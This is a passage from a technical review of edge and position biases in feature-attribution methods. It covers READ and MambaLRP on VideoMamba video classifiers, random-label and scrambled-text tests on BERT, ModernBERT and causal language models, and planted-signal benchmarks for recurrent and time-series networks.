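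MambaLRP's third repair applies to the scan. It holds $\bar A_t$, $\bar B_t$ and $C_t$ constant, which makes the scan linear. In the paper's tests, leaving out this repair worsened the explanations the most. With the repair, relevance travels back through the same product of decays that the content passed through, so tokens near the readout receive more relevance, other things equal. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues saw a similar pattern when a Mamba language model continued long documents. Relevance was concentrated on the last few tokens, although some of the most relevant tokens were spread over the whole context.

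*READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) holds the same coefficients constant but computes each token's term in the sum directly, without a backward pass. It then projects each term, which is a vector, onto a direction that represents the class. The network normalises the class token's state before classifying it, so lengthening the state doesn't change the class score, and READ's direction leaves out contributions that would only lengthen it. READ also averages the direction over the change each layer makes, because a single derivative is a poor guide to large changes and the first layer moves the state by 97 per cent of its length. The resulting score is positive for evidence for the class and negative for evidence against it.

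READ then corrects the frame scores for position. The score of frame $t$ is

$$\tau_t=\frac{\bar\Phi_t}{\sqrt{\bar\pi_t}}$$

where $\bar\Phi_t$ is the frame's average projected score. The prior $\bar\pi_t$ is the same kind of sum with the token content and all signs removed, so it estimates how much could reach the readout from that frame. Because of the square root, the division removes only part of the slope. With a decay of 0.999, frame 15's weight relative to frame 0 rises from 5 to 23 per cent.

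The prior is not fully independent of what the frame contains, as Trędowicz and colleagues describe it, because it includes the step sizes and the input matrix, which the network computes from the content. If the network doubles a token's contribution by choosing a larger step, the prior also doubles, and the score rises by a factor of only 1.4. The correction therefore removes some of the selection that Mamba was designed to perform.

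Holding the coefficients constant has another drawback in both READ and MambaLRP. A scene change that makes the network take large steps can erase everything already in memory, but neither method gives the scene change any relevance for this. Kakati and Puhan (2026) avoid the problem in *MambaLIFT* by dividing relevance among the step size, the input matrix and the content. They tested this only on images, and caution that even exact conservation doesn't show that an explanation is causally valid.

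### Counting the clips that peak at frame 0

Trędowicz and colleagues counted how often the highest frame score fell on frame 0 in 300 clips each from Something-Something, Kinetics and COIN (a collection of instructional videos). The tiny, small and medium VideoMamba models had 7, 26 and 74 million parameters, and took 32 frames for COIN and 16 for the other two datasets. Layer-CAM is a method related to class activation maps that combines activations with gradients. The figures are percentages of clips.

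| Dataset | Model | Chance | Layer-CAM | Integrated gradients | MambaLRP | READ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something-Something | Tiny | 6.2 | 29.0 | 17.7 | 23.3 | 3.3 |
| | Small | 6.2 | 89.3 | 10.7 | 35.7 | 6.7 |
| | Medium | 6.2 | 89.0 | 18.3 | 28.0 | 8.3 |
| Kinetics | Tiny | 6.2 | 36.7 | 26.0 | 44.3 | 12.3 |
| | Small | 6.2 | 86.7 | 14.7 | 67.0 | 28.0 |
| | Medium | 6.2 | 87.3 | 25.3 | 55.0 | 26.3 |
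| COIN | Tiny | 3.1 | 16.0 | 10.7 | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| | Small | 3.1 | 71.7 | 9.0 | 12.7 | 3.7 |
| | Medium | 3.1 | 67.7 | 11.7 | 11.7 | 1.0 |

Even random scores would sometimes exceed chance in a sample of 300, so Trędowicz and colleagues set a threshold two standard errors above it. For $T$ frames this is

$$\frac1T+2\sqrt{\frac{\tfrac1T\left(1-\tfrac1T\right)}{300}}$$

With 16 frames, the threshold is 6.25 + 2.80, or about 9 per cent. With 32 frames, it is 3.13 + 2.01, or about 5 per cent. The three older methods exceed the threshold in all nine rows. READ stays below it on Something-Something and COIN but exceeds it on Kinetics with every model.

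The threshold only detects counts that are too high, but READ's 3.3 per cent on Something-Something and its two results of 1.0 per cent on COIN are slightly more than two standard errors below chance, so READ may overcorrect there. READ also does not always have the lowest count. With the small model on Kinetics, integrated gradients put the peak on frame 0 about half as often as READ did.

Scan order can't explain all of these figures. The tiny and small models have the same number of layers and scan the same tokens in the same order, yet Layer-CAM's count on Something-Something is 29 per cent for the tiny model and 89 per cent for the small one, so the learned weights evidently matter. The dataset also matters, since MambaLRP's count for the small model is 36 per cent on Something-Something and 67 per cent on Kinetics, both with 16 frames.

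One reason for the difference may be that Kinetics is "scene-related", as Li and colleagues call it. If a swimming pool is visible in every frame, the network can recognise swimming from whichever frame has faded least. On Something-Something, where the classes depend on how somebody handles an object, a single frame often isn't enough. The data may also contribute directly, since Fan and colleagues found more relevance at both ends of Kinetics clips in other network designs.

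### The same test on noise

To separate the effect of position from that of content, Trędowicz and colleagues ran the methods on 40 clips of Gaussian noise and correlated each frame's relevance score with its frame number. A negative correlation means that relevance falls from the first frame to the last. On the Something-Something model, the correlation was −0.72 for MambaLRP and +0.07 for READ, close to the +0.04 for random scores. On the Kinetics model, it was −0.51 for MambaLRP, −0.50 for Layer-CAM and −0.29 for READ.

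These correlations measure how consistently relevance falls, but not by how much. A profile that declines evenly by 1 per cent over the whole clip has a correlation of −1, while one with all its relevance on frame 0 has a correlation of only −0.42. The invented decay of 0.999 gives −0.93. The edge effects of Layer-CAM and MambaLRP on Kinetics may therefore differ in strength even though their correlations match.

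READ's signed projection explains part of its advantage. The decay shrinks positive and negative contributions alike, so if they balance within each frame, every frame averages about zero and no slope remains. But early frames still have larger scores in both directions. Suppose the frame scores are independent and normally distributed around zero, and their spread shrinks by 18 per cent from each frame to the next. The correlation is then zero on average, but frame 0 has the highest score in about 25 per cent of clips. Dividing by the square root of the prior lowers this to about 18 per cent, still nearly three times chance. A method should therefore pass both tests, and READ does on Something-Something.

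If most contributions to the explained class are positive, they no longer cancel and the slope returns, which may be why READ fails on Kinetics. The choice of direction also matters. When Trędowicz and colleagues replaced the averaged direction with a single derivative at the end of the network, READ's correlations fell to −0.30 and −0.40. By these figures, the averaged direction accounts for about half of the gap between READ and MambaLRP on each dataset, although they say it accounts for most of the difference.

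### Is the slope an error?

The slope on noise clips must come from the network or the attribution method. If it comes from the network's fading memory, the attribution is correct. The size of the slope may still differ between noise and real videos, because Mamba computes its decay from the input and noise may produce unusual step sizes.

Comparing methods on one network gives firmer evidence. On Something-Something with the small model, Layer-CAM puts the peak on frame 0 in 89 per cent of clips, while integrated gradients does so in 11 per cent. Both methods are supposed to show how much each frame contributed to the class score, and neither corrects for position. At least one must therefore be inaccurate, but the disagreement doesn't show which.

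READ divides its scores by the prior, which makes them harder to compare with MambaLRP's. After the division, a READ frame score roughly measures the frame's contribution relative to what one would expect from its position. Frame 0 could therefore contribute the most, as MambaLRP indicates, and still contribute no more than expected for its position, as READ indicates. A fairer comparison would apply the same correction to both methods or to neither. Part of the slope may be real, since MambaLRP's frame ranking did better than READ's in removal tests on Something-Something, where READ's slope disappears.

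Another experiment by Trędowicz and colleagues raises doubts about READ itself. For 40 pairs of clips per dataset, they ran one clip through the network while copying in some internal values from the other. Copying only the gates gave the second clip's predicted class in 88 per cent of pairs on Something-Something and 92 per cent on Kinetics. Copying the step sizes, input matrices and output matrices did so in at most 2 per cent.

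Trędowicz and colleagues take this as support for READ, which uses each gate's actual value as a fixed multiplier. But a fixed multiplier gives no relevance to the frames that set the gate. If the gates carry most of the information about the class, READ may miss much of how the frames affect the prediction. MambaLRP's halving rule at least lets relevance flow through the gate.

The paper also evaluates its own method, and it examines several of that method's settings on the datasets used in the comparison. The paper's faster version of MambaLRP reproduces the released code's token rankings, so a poor reimplementation of the rival method is not the problem. All the results come from VideoMamba classifiers with a class token, and the paper makes no claim about other readouts.

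Moving the class token would test the scan explanation. Vision Mamba, the image model VideoMamba is based on, has its class token in the middle of the sequence. In a video model built that way, the middle frames would be closest to the readout in both directions, so the peak should move there. Adding noise to individual frames, as Wang and colleagues did with pixels, would then show whether the output really depends more on the frames near the class token.

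### A check that all the methods pass

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced a widely used test of attribution methods. The test replaces a network's learned weights with random ones and compares the explanations before and after. If the explanations hardly change, they can't depend on what the network learned.

All four methods pass this test on VideoMamba. For Layer-CAM, MambaLRP and READ, the correlation between the two maps does not exceed 0.1 in any of the nine combinations of dataset and model. For integrated gradients on the small Something-Something model, it is 0.01. Yet Layer-CAM, MambaLRP and integrated gradients favour frame 0 in all nine combinations, so the test does not detect this preference.

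The reason may be that the test compares whole maps, with a score for each of more than 3,000 patches. If both maps contain the same slope over time, and it accounts for 5 per cent of the variation in each while the rest is unrelated, their correlation is only 0.05, which looks like a clear pass. Comparing average frame profiles, as Anders and colleagues did for C3D, would be more sensitive to the slope.

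A related test does separate the methods. Trędowicz and colleagues correlated each method's map for the target class with its map for another class chosen at random. The correlations were 0.70 to 0.77 for Layer-CAM and within 0.14 of zero for MambaLRP and READ. Layer-CAM's maps therefore depend little on the class they are meant to explain, which is a stronger reason to distrust them than the first-frame counts are.

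*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of weight randomisation also depend on the data. The correct map is generally unknown, so its experiments used images containing two objects and networks trained to classify only one of them. The methods tested highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps looked clearly different from those of a random network.

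## Random labels and scrambled text: several methods on one model

Attributions can favour certain positions even when a network was trained on random labels, where no position helps to predict the class. Kamp and colleagues showed this in December 2025 by applying six attribution methods to the same networks, and concluded that the bias comes from the methods rather than the networks. Their comparison shows that the choice of method matters a great deal, but it is weaker evidence that the networks don't contribute, because a network may respond to position without having learned anything useful. A 2026 study of language models scrambled the words of a text instead, which rules out word order as the cause but still doesn't separate the effect of the network from that of the method.

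### A task with nothing to learn

In an older check, researchers retrain a network on shuffled labels and see whether its explanations change. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls this check necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass it and still be uninformative. Kamp and colleagues set a stricter standard, arguing that explanations should have no preferred position if the labels are random.

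The inputs were sequences of 20 tokens. One dataset contained only periods and commas in random order, another contained a mix of "table", "the" and periods, and a third contained a fixed set of different punctuation marks in shuffled order. Each dataset had 8,000 training and 1,000 test sequences, randomly assigned to two equally common classes. The networks were BERT, with 110 million parameters, and the newer ModernBERT, with 149 million. Both are encoders, in which every token can attend to tokens on either side, so they lack the causal mask that favours early tokens in other language models.

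Kamp and colleagues started from the published pretrained weights and trained ten copies of each network per dataset, each with a different random seed. As expected, the copies classified the test sequences at about chance level. Two of the six attribution methods were LIME and a version of SHAP. The other four were the plain gradient and integrated gradients, each with and without multiplication by the input. For each test sequence, they recorded only the position of the highest-scoring token, excluding the special markers at either end.

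### Three distances between profiles

All three of their measures use the Jensen-Shannon distance between two frequency distributions $P$ and $Q$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_i P_i\log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i Q_i\log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}},\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Suppose that, in a window of four tokens, the top score falls on the first token in 70 per cent of cases and on each of the others in 10 per cent. The uniform reference is 0.25 everywhere, so $M$ is 0.475 for the first token and 0.175 for the others. The first sum is 0.149 and the second 0.154. Their average is 0.152, and the distance is its square root, 0.39.

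Consistency across seeds is the average distance between the profiles of each pair of the ten copies, so a low value means the copies agree. Kamp and colleagues calculate the distance from uniform by pooling the ten profiles and comparing the result with the uniform reference. The distance from other methods is the average distance between one method's pooled profile and those of the other five.

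Pooling can hide a bias. If each copy favoured a different pair of positions, the pooled profile would be flat, and only the first measure would detect the bias. Finding out which end of the sequence a bias favours requires looking at the profiles themselves, because every measure treats a peak at the start and an equal peak at the end as equally far from uniform.

### What the six methods found

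The table gives distances from uniform for the period-comma data. Each percentage is the share of top scores that one position would need to produce that distance if the other 19 split the rest equally. With no bias, the share would be 5 per cent. Even then, chance would put 10,000 top scores about 0.02 from uniform.

| Method | BERT | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.53 (60%) | 0.66 (76%) |
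| Integrated gradients, without input | 0.11 (12%) | 0.16 (16%) |
| Integrated gradients, times input | 0.31 (32%) | 0.34 (36%) |

The two networks lean in different directions. BERT's explanations tend to favour late tokens, while the plain gradient for ModernBERT strongly favours the first.

Part of the contrast between the methods comes from the software. Kamp and colleagues used ferret, a library for explaining language models, with its default settings. Ferret computes the plain gradient with another library, Captum, which by default discards the sign of every derivative. Each token enters the network as a vector of 768 numbers, and ferret adds up the scores for those numbers. In the other gradient methods the scores keep their signs, so many of them cancel.

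In a count of top scores, this can make the same modest edge effect in the network look enormous with one method and negligible with the other. Suppose the derivatives are independent random numbers, typically 10 per cent larger at the first token than elsewhere. Summing their absolute values would put the first token on top in roughly nine sequences out of ten. Summing their signed values would do so in only 6 or 7 per cent, barely more than chance.

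The middle row, which has the lowest distances, shows integrated gradients without the multiplication by the input that Sundararajan and colleagues included in their definition. Without that step, the scores no longer add up to the change in the output. The last row shows the usual form, which is still much less biased than the plain gradient, but the gap is about half as large as in the middle row.

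Kamp and colleagues also measured bias towards particular tokens, such as periods over commas. Averaged over the methods, this bias was higher for ModernBERT than for the other model on all three datasets (0.15 against 0.05, 0.06 against 0.04 and 0.29 against 0.19). Because ModernBERT showed less position bias overall, they describe a trade-off between token bias and position bias. The period-comma figures above don't fit that pattern, since ModernBERT has the higher position bias in every row. Two networks are also too few to establish a trade-off, especially when they differ in size, training text and positional encoding.

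### Three causal sentences in every order

Random punctuation is very different from ordinary text, so Kamp and colleagues added a task that the networks could learn. They took sentences from documents on climate change, Russian politics and traffic congestion, and joined them in groups of three. All three sentences stated a causal relation in half of the inputs, and none did in the other half. Each group appeared in all six possible orders, giving 5,400 training inputs and 600 test inputs. Both networks learned to distinguish the two classes, with F1 scores above 0.98.

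If one sentence in a set has the clearest causal wording, it comes first in two of the six orders, second in two and last in two. A method that always picks that sentence will therefore have its top scores spread evenly over the three positions. With BERT, the top token was somewhat more often in the last sentence, especially when no sentence was causal. The bias on the random data was in the same direction. ModernBERT was less biased overall. Its distances from uniform were 0.01 to 0.03 on non-causal inputs, but on causal inputs they ranged from 0.01 for LIME to 0.11 for SHAP. With three positions, 0.11 corresponds to about 46 per cent of top scores in one sentence instead of 33.

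The six orders rule out the data as a cause of BERT's bias towards the last sentence, because every sentence occurs equally often in every position. The network could still be the cause. All three sentences in an input have the same label, so a network that used only the last one could classify nearly everything correctly, and nothing in the training would penalize this. A better test would use inputs with one causal sentence and two non-causal ones. If BERT detected the causal sentence more reliably at the end than at the start, the bias would be a property of the network.

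### Does the bias stem from the method?

On the random data and on most of the causal data, the method that differed most from the other five was also the furthest from uniform. Kamp and colleagues take this as evidence that unusual explanations are more likely to be wrong. Since their data gave no position an advantage, they expect the bias to come from "the method itself and not from the backbone model" (the network).

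Because the methods disagree, the network alone can't explain the profiles. But two methods can disagree and both be correct if one measures influence and the other measures contribution.

The link between the two distances is also partly arithmetic. Jensen-Shannon distances obey the triangle inequality, so a method far from uniform must also be far from any method close to uniform. The plain gradient on ModernBERT is 0.66 from uniform. If the other five methods were 0.25 from uniform on average, its average distance from them would be at least 0.41, whatever the network was doing. The majority of methods can also be wrong. If a network depended mostly on its first token and only one method detected this, that method would have the highest score on both measures.

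Kamp and colleagues' test of randomness gives a reason to suspect that the networks are a source of the edge effects. For every combination of network, method and dataset, the profiles of the ten copies differed more from each other than randomly chosen positions would. The method was the same for all ten copies, so a fixed preference in the method can't explain the differences. Random sampling in LIME and SHAP might explain a little of the variation, but the plain gradient involves no sampling. The copies must have differed in how they responded to position, or at least to tokens at different positions.

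A network can learn nothing from its labels and still respond to position. BERT and ModernBERT had been trained on large amounts of text, and random labels give them no reason to unlearn what they picked up there. *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (2020) traced consistently large values in a few of BERT's neurons to its positional embeddings, the learned vectors that encode each token's position. Training on random labels can also leave structure in the weights. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2020) showed for image networks that the weights align with the main directions of variation in the inputs even when the labels are entirely random.

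Counting top scores also hides how small such a response may be. If a network's output varies only between 0.500 and 0.501, some token still gets the highest score every time, so a tiny dependence on the first token would show up as a large peak in the counts.

Other researchers have tested encoders for position bias without using attribution methods. *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models* (2024) inserted irrelevant text into documents and measured how far this moved the embedding, the vector a network uses to summarise the whole text. Inserting the text at the start reduced the similarity to the original by up to 12.3 per cent more than inserting it at the end. In *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026) joined three to six Wikipedia articles in many different orders. The embedding of the whole document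 best represented whichever article came first. The position bias is therefore in the networks, at least for long documents.

Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, studied BERT and ModernBERT themselves, along with other pretrained networks. Before any further training, the encoders had a mild bias towards the start of a text. They then trained each network to find documents that answer a question, with the answers confined to the first, middle or last third. In all eight networks, the bias shifted towards the part of the text where the training answers were. Spreading the answers evenly reduced the bias but didn't always remove it. BERT still scored 14 per cent lower at its worst answer position than at its best, compared with 28 per cent after training on early answers and 53 per cent after training on late ones.

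These results fit ModernBERT's peak at the first token but not BERT's lean towards the end. ModernBERT's peak could therefore be a real property of the network that the plain gradient magnifies. The mismatch for BERT is stronger evidence for Kamp and colleagues' conclusion, but it doesn't prove that the methods are wrong about BERT, because finding documents is a different task from classifying 20 punctuation marks. Running the six methods on the pretrained networks before the random-label training would show how much of each profile was already there.

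### Why the faithfulness scores could not settle it

Kamp and colleagues tried to check the explanations with two common measures of faithfulness. Comprehensiveness is the drop in a class's probability after removing the top-scoring token, and sufficiency is the drop after removing all the other tokens. (The paper's prose swaps the two definitions, but its equations are correct.) A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. On the punctuation data, all methods scored between −0.07 and 0.01 on both measures, so the measures did not show that the plain gradient was more biased than the other methods.

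The scores would have been close to zero even if the networks had depended heavily on the top token. Kamp and colleagues measured the change in probability for the true label, which is random in this experiment. Suppose a network gives class A a probability of 0.9, and removing the token lowers this to 0.5. If the true label is A, the drop is 0.4. If it is B, the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.5, which counts as a drop of −0.4. Since both labels are equally common, the average is zero. The cancellation is exact only if the method picks the same token whichever label it explains, but this should be roughly true of the plain gradient, which has no sign. *ERASER* (2019), the benchmark whose formulas they followed, uses the predicted class instead and would give 0.4 in both cases.

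If the networks' outputs hardly changed with their inputs, switching to the predicted class would not have been enough. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows that the range of possible scores depends on the network. In its example, perfectly accurate explanations of two linear models have comprehensiveness scores of 0.75 and 0.90, which differ only because the second model relies on fewer inputs. By the same logic, if removing tokens never changes a network's output by more than 0.01, no method can score above 0.01, however accurate it is.

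Removing tokens can also disturb what is being tested. When ferret deletes a token, it closes the gap, so every later token moves one position earlier. The change in the output then reflects both the missing token and the shift in the others. Replacing the token with a mask, which ferret also allows, keeps the positions fixed.

Kamp and colleagues sensibly concluded that these measures can't detect bias in networks that failed to learn their task. They suggest using near-zero scores to confirm that a network found no accidental clue to the labels. That is reasonable, but a network can respond to position without gaining accuracy from it.

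### Scrambled text in language models

Random labels remove any connection between a position and the correct answer. For a network that predicts the next word, one can instead scramble the text so that neighbouring words are unrelated. Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh did this in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, using the ten-word sliding window described earlier. They studied four causal language models (GPT-2, GPT-Neo-2.7B, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B) on eight texts: two spoken stories, three Wikipedia articles and three scientific abstracts. For the control, they shuffled all the words of one story.

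Their attribution method, layer conductance, applies integrated gradients to the states inside the network. Each layer has one state, or slot, per token. If $h_{\ell,s,d}$ is number $d$ in the state at slot $s$ of layer $\ell$, and $\alpha$ takes the input from an all-zero baseline to the real text, the slot's relevance for the predicted word's score $S$ is

$$C_\ell(s)=\sum_d\int_0^1\frac{\partial S}{\partial h_{\ell,s,d}}\,\frac{\partial h_{\ell,s,d}}{\partial\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

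Rahimi and colleagues measured recency as the share of relevance on the last two of the ten words, and primacy as the share on the first two. Under the uniform reference, each share would be 0.2. Recency was about 0.3 to 0.4 in early layers and grew with depth in all four models, until nearly all the relevance in the final layer was on the last word. Primacy was weaker and peaked in the early layers, at more than 0.25 in Llama-3 and GPT-Neo, but it was low throughout Phi-2.

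The method scores slots, and by the deeper layers a slot no longer stands for one word, so high scores for the last slots don't show that deep layers depend mostly on recent words. The network predicts the next word from the last slot alone, so in the final layer that slot must get all the relevance, for any text and any weights. In the two-layer example with residual connections, four tokens of equal value contribute 0.26, 0.19, 0.16 and 0.39 at the input. After one layer, the slots have shares of 0.125, 0.125, 0.125 and 0.625, and after two layers the last slot has everything. The contributions of the four words are the same throughout, but attention has moved their content into the last slot. Only the profile at the input is comparable with the relevance profiles of other methods.

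Scrambling the words left the profiles almost unchanged. For every layer of every model, the average correlation between the profiles of different texts, including the scrambled one, was above 0.99. In a scrambled story, the last word is no more useful for predicting the next word than any other, so the recency peak doesn't depend on the input text. The models could still have learned to rely on the last word from training on ordinary text, where it does help predict the next.

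The correlation is much less informative about the first words, because it depends mostly on the peak at the end. For example, suppose the last word has a share of 0.55 and each of the other nine has 0.05. If the first word's share doubles to 0.10 and the eight middle words lose the same amount in total, the new profile still has a correlation of 0.994 with the original. Scrambling could therefore have doubled or halved the primacy effect in some layers without bringing the correlation below 0.99.

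Relevance also depended partly on the words themselves. Function words such as "the" and "of" gained more relevance near the end than nouns and verbs did, while nouns and verbs had more relevance at the start. With windows of 50 words, these differences appeared only in the early layers, but the recency effect still grew with depth and the middle of the window had even less relevance.

Rahimi and colleagues also argue that the stability under scrambling makes it unlikely that the pattern is specific to their attribution method. That doesn't follow, because a method that assigned extra relevance to the last slot regardless of what the network did would produce the same profile for scrambled and ordinary text. A better test would be to apply a second method to the same windows, or the same method to an untrained copy of each model.

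## Planted evidence: can a method find a signal at a known time?

Random labels remove all useful information from the input. The opposite test plants the only useful information at a known time and checks whether the attribution method finds it. Ismail and colleagues ran this test on recurrent networks and reported that gradient scores miss signals far from the end of the window. In most of these cases, though, the network had missed the signal too, so low scores there may have been correct. Newer benchmarks tend to place the signal at random and average the scores over all positions, which hides edge effects.

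### Boxes of signal in noise

Each artificial recording had 100 time steps, with 100 noise values at each step. Ismail and colleagues chose a "box", a block of features over a stretch of time, and added 1 to the values inside it for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. The box covered steps 0 to 30, 30 to 70 or 70 to 100. Nothing outside it differs between the classes, so a network that classifies new recordings correctly must have used the box. If relevance falls elsewhere, the attribution method has missed the evidence. The test cannot be used to judge the method if the network's accuracy is at chance level.

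They scored each map of gradient relevance $R$ by its weighted Jaccard similarity to the absolute values of the input:

$$J=\frac{\sum_i \min(|x_i|,R_i)}{\sum_i \max(|x_i|,R_i)}$$

The noise outside the box also counts in the denominator, so even an ideal map scores well below 1. If the box spanned all 100 features for 30 steps, a map with 1 inside it and 0 outside would score about 0.23. The values in the table are therefore better than they look. Each cell gives the overlap, then the network's accuracy as a percentage.

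| Network | Early box | Middle box | Late box |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.000 (53.4) | 0.000 (98.6) | 0.019 (100.0) |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 0.000 (50.7) | 0.000 (53.2) | 0.013 (100.0) |
| LSTM, max pooling | 0.002 (99.9) | 0.001 (100.0) | 0.002 (100.0) |
| LSTM, mean pooling | 0.007 (99.9) | 0.038 (100.0) | 0.033 (99.9) |
| LSTM, self-attention | 0.048 (100.0) | 0.048 (100.0) | 0.045 (100.0) |
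| LSTM, input-cell attention | 0.103 (100.0) | 0.124 (100.0) | 0.110 (100.0) |
| LSTM, both kinds of attention | 0.124 (100.0) | 0.014 (99.9) | 0.014 (100.0) |

The LSTM with an early box, the paper's main illustration of vanishing relevance, was right only 53.4 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. It never learned the signal, so its gradient could not be expected to highlight the box. The bidirectional network also failed to learn the signal when the box was early or in the middle. In three further datasets, with boxes in varying places or several boxes per recording, both networks' accuracy stayed between 49 and 52 per cent.

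For the middle box, however, the overlap was 0.000, even though the LSTM classified 98.6 per cent of recordings correctly and can only have done so by using steps 30 to 70. The overlap alone could mislead, because it shrinks when all relevance values are small, even if they are in the right place. The summed difference between the map and an ideal one rules out this explanation. It is exactly 1 for a blank map and was 1.003 for the LSTM. Because relevance values lie between 0 and 1, a result above 1 means that more relevance fell outside the box than inside it.

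This explanation failed to show where the evidence was, but the gradient may still have measured influence correctly. Once the network has stored strong evidence from the box, a small change in the box may barely change the output, while new noise next to the readout may change it more.

Poor localisation isn't always an edge effect, either. The network with max pooling, whose readout takes each unit's largest value over time, was almost perfectly accurate at all three positions, but its gradient missed the box at all three.

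### Changing the network instead of the method

Ismail and colleagues proposed input-cell attention as a remedy. At each step, the LSTM receives learned weighted averages of all the inputs so far instead of only the current one. This gives early inputs a direct path to the last step, so their gradient no longer has to pass through the chain of forget gates. Ordinary self-attention averages the LSTM's states instead of its inputs. Neither network favoured late boxes, but the overlap was roughly twice as high with input-cell attention.

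Input-cell attention produces a different network, so it can't explain an LSTM that is already trained. When the box moved from recording to recording, its accuracy was 77.6 per cent, against 100 per cent with self-attention. Combining the two reversed the bias. The early box scored 0.124 and the others 0.014, with accuracy near 100 per cent throughout. In the combined network, an early input enters every later average and every later state can reach the readout, so early inputs probably have the most routes to the readout, as they do in a causal transformer.

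The brain scans provide a version of this test on real data. Each recording had 38 time steps from a gambling or memory task, followed by 10 steps of rest. The rest period was uninformative, since a network trained on it alone performed at chance level. Yet most of the LSTM's top-scoring inputs came from the rest period, which made up only 21 per cent of the window.

The LSTM was clearly not at fault here, because it had used task information that its own gradient ranked too low. Removing the top tenth of inputs according to that gradient lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2 per cent, while removing the top tenth according to the input-cell network lowered it by 6 per cent.

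### Does saliency-guided training remove the bias?

Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, kept the LSTM and changed how it learns. During training, they replace the inputs with the smallest gradients by random values, which turns a recording $x$ into $\tilde x$. The network $f$ then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(f(x),y)+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(\tilde x)\big)$$

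The first term is the usual classification error for the label $y$. The second grows with the difference between the class probabilities for the two versions, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The network therefore learns to keep small gradients only for inputs it doesn't need.

They repeated the experiment with early, middle and late boxes and measured precision (how much of the top-ranked input lies in the box) and recall (how much of the box is top-ranked). After ordinary training, both rose as the box moved later. After saliency-guided training, the LSTM found the box wherever it was, and they concluded there was "no time bias".

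But a method can be equally poor at every position. The same paper reports results on ten synthetic datasets with 50 steps and 50 features. The LSTM reached 99 or 100 per cent accuracy on them. The table gives average precision minus that of random scores, so a negative value means the method did worse than guessing. The temporal convolutional network (TCN) slides filters along the time axis.

| Network and attribution method | Ordinary training | Saliency-guided training |
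|---|---|---|
| LSTM, gradient | −0.113 | −0.119 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | −0.083 | −0.024 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention, integrated gradients | 0.188 | 0.245 |
| TCN, integrated gradients | 0.233 | 0.291 |
| Transformer, integrated gradients | 0.061 | 0.044 |

For the LSTM, the plain gradient had below-random precision on all ten datasets, even after saliency-guided training. Integrated gradients had above-random precision on five. The training improved recall, which rose from 0.017 below random to 0.019 above it for the plain gradient. Changing the network had a much larger effect than changing the training.

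These tests also can't show whether the method has the side effect of training the network to ignore early evidence. If the gradient has already faded at early steps, those steps will be masked first, and the second term rewards the network for ignoring them. When the data contain only a single box, the network has to use it. In real data with evidence at both ends of the window, the network could learn to rely on the late evidence alone. The explanation would then be more accurate, but only because the network had become more biased.

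### Random placement hides edge effects

Later benchmarks use more varied signals. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) planted a level shift, a pulse, a sine wave or a trend in 150 steps of noise. The pattern lasted 30 or 60 steps, and its strength or length differed between the two classes. Two convolutional networks, ResNet and InceptionTime, classified the series with at least 90 per cent accuracy in all but one case.

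The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect ranking is 1. It ranged from −0.18 for occlusion on long level shifts to 0.75 for the plain gradient on strong pulses, both with InceptionTime. The class with the stronger or longer pattern usually scored higher. For sine waves of different strengths, the stronger class's average score was more than double the weaker class's.

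Baer and colleagues put the pattern at a random position in each recording so that the networks could not use position as a clue, but they report averages over all positions. A method that scored 0.6 on late signals and 0 on early ones would get the same average of 0.3 as a method that scored 0.3 everywhere.

Random placement also produces an uneven relevance profile. A 60-step pattern can start at 91 different steps in a 150-step window. Only one of these starts covers the first step, while 60 cover a given step in the middle. If all starts are equally likely, the pattern covers the first step in 1 per cent of recordings and a middle step in 66 per cent. A perfect method's average profile would therefore dip at both ends, and comparing it with the uniform reference would suggest an edge effect that comes entirely from the data.

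*xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) provides a software package for building such tests. It stores the location of every planted pattern, so splitting the scores by position would take little extra work. Baer also warns that if the data generation process leaves other differences between the classes, the network may use those shortcuts instead of the planted pattern.

The 2025 experiments may contain such a shortcut. In one dataset, both classes have a level shift of height 2, which lasts 30 steps in one class and 60 in the other. Baer and colleagues standardised the recordings before training. If they did this separately for each recording, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, the background noise would be centred on about −0.31 in the first class and −0.57 in the second. A network could then separate the classes almost perfectly from the background noise alone.

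For the 60-step class, integrated gradients scored −0.10 with both networks, slightly worse than chance. This would be expected if the evidence lay partly in the background. Baer and colleagues suggest instead that relevance concentrates on the moments when the level changes. In either case, the attributions could be faithful to the network despite the low score.

Planted signals are still a standard test for new methods. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) compares explanations of a transformer on several synthetic datasets, and includes saliency-guided training among the rival methods. *TimeSliver* (2026) also scores methods by precision and recall at known time points. An overall ranking on such data doesn't show whether a method works as well at the edges of a sequence as in the middle.

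### Old and recent signals in forecasting

In *Learning Temporal Saliency for Time Series Forecasting with Cross-Scale Attention*, Delibasoglu and Heintz (2025) deliberately varied the position of the signal. They built eight forecasting datasets whose targets depend on chosen past values. Four datasets emphasise recent values and the other four emphasise older ones. For example, the target depends on the last 15 steps in one dataset and on values from 71 to 77 steps back in another.

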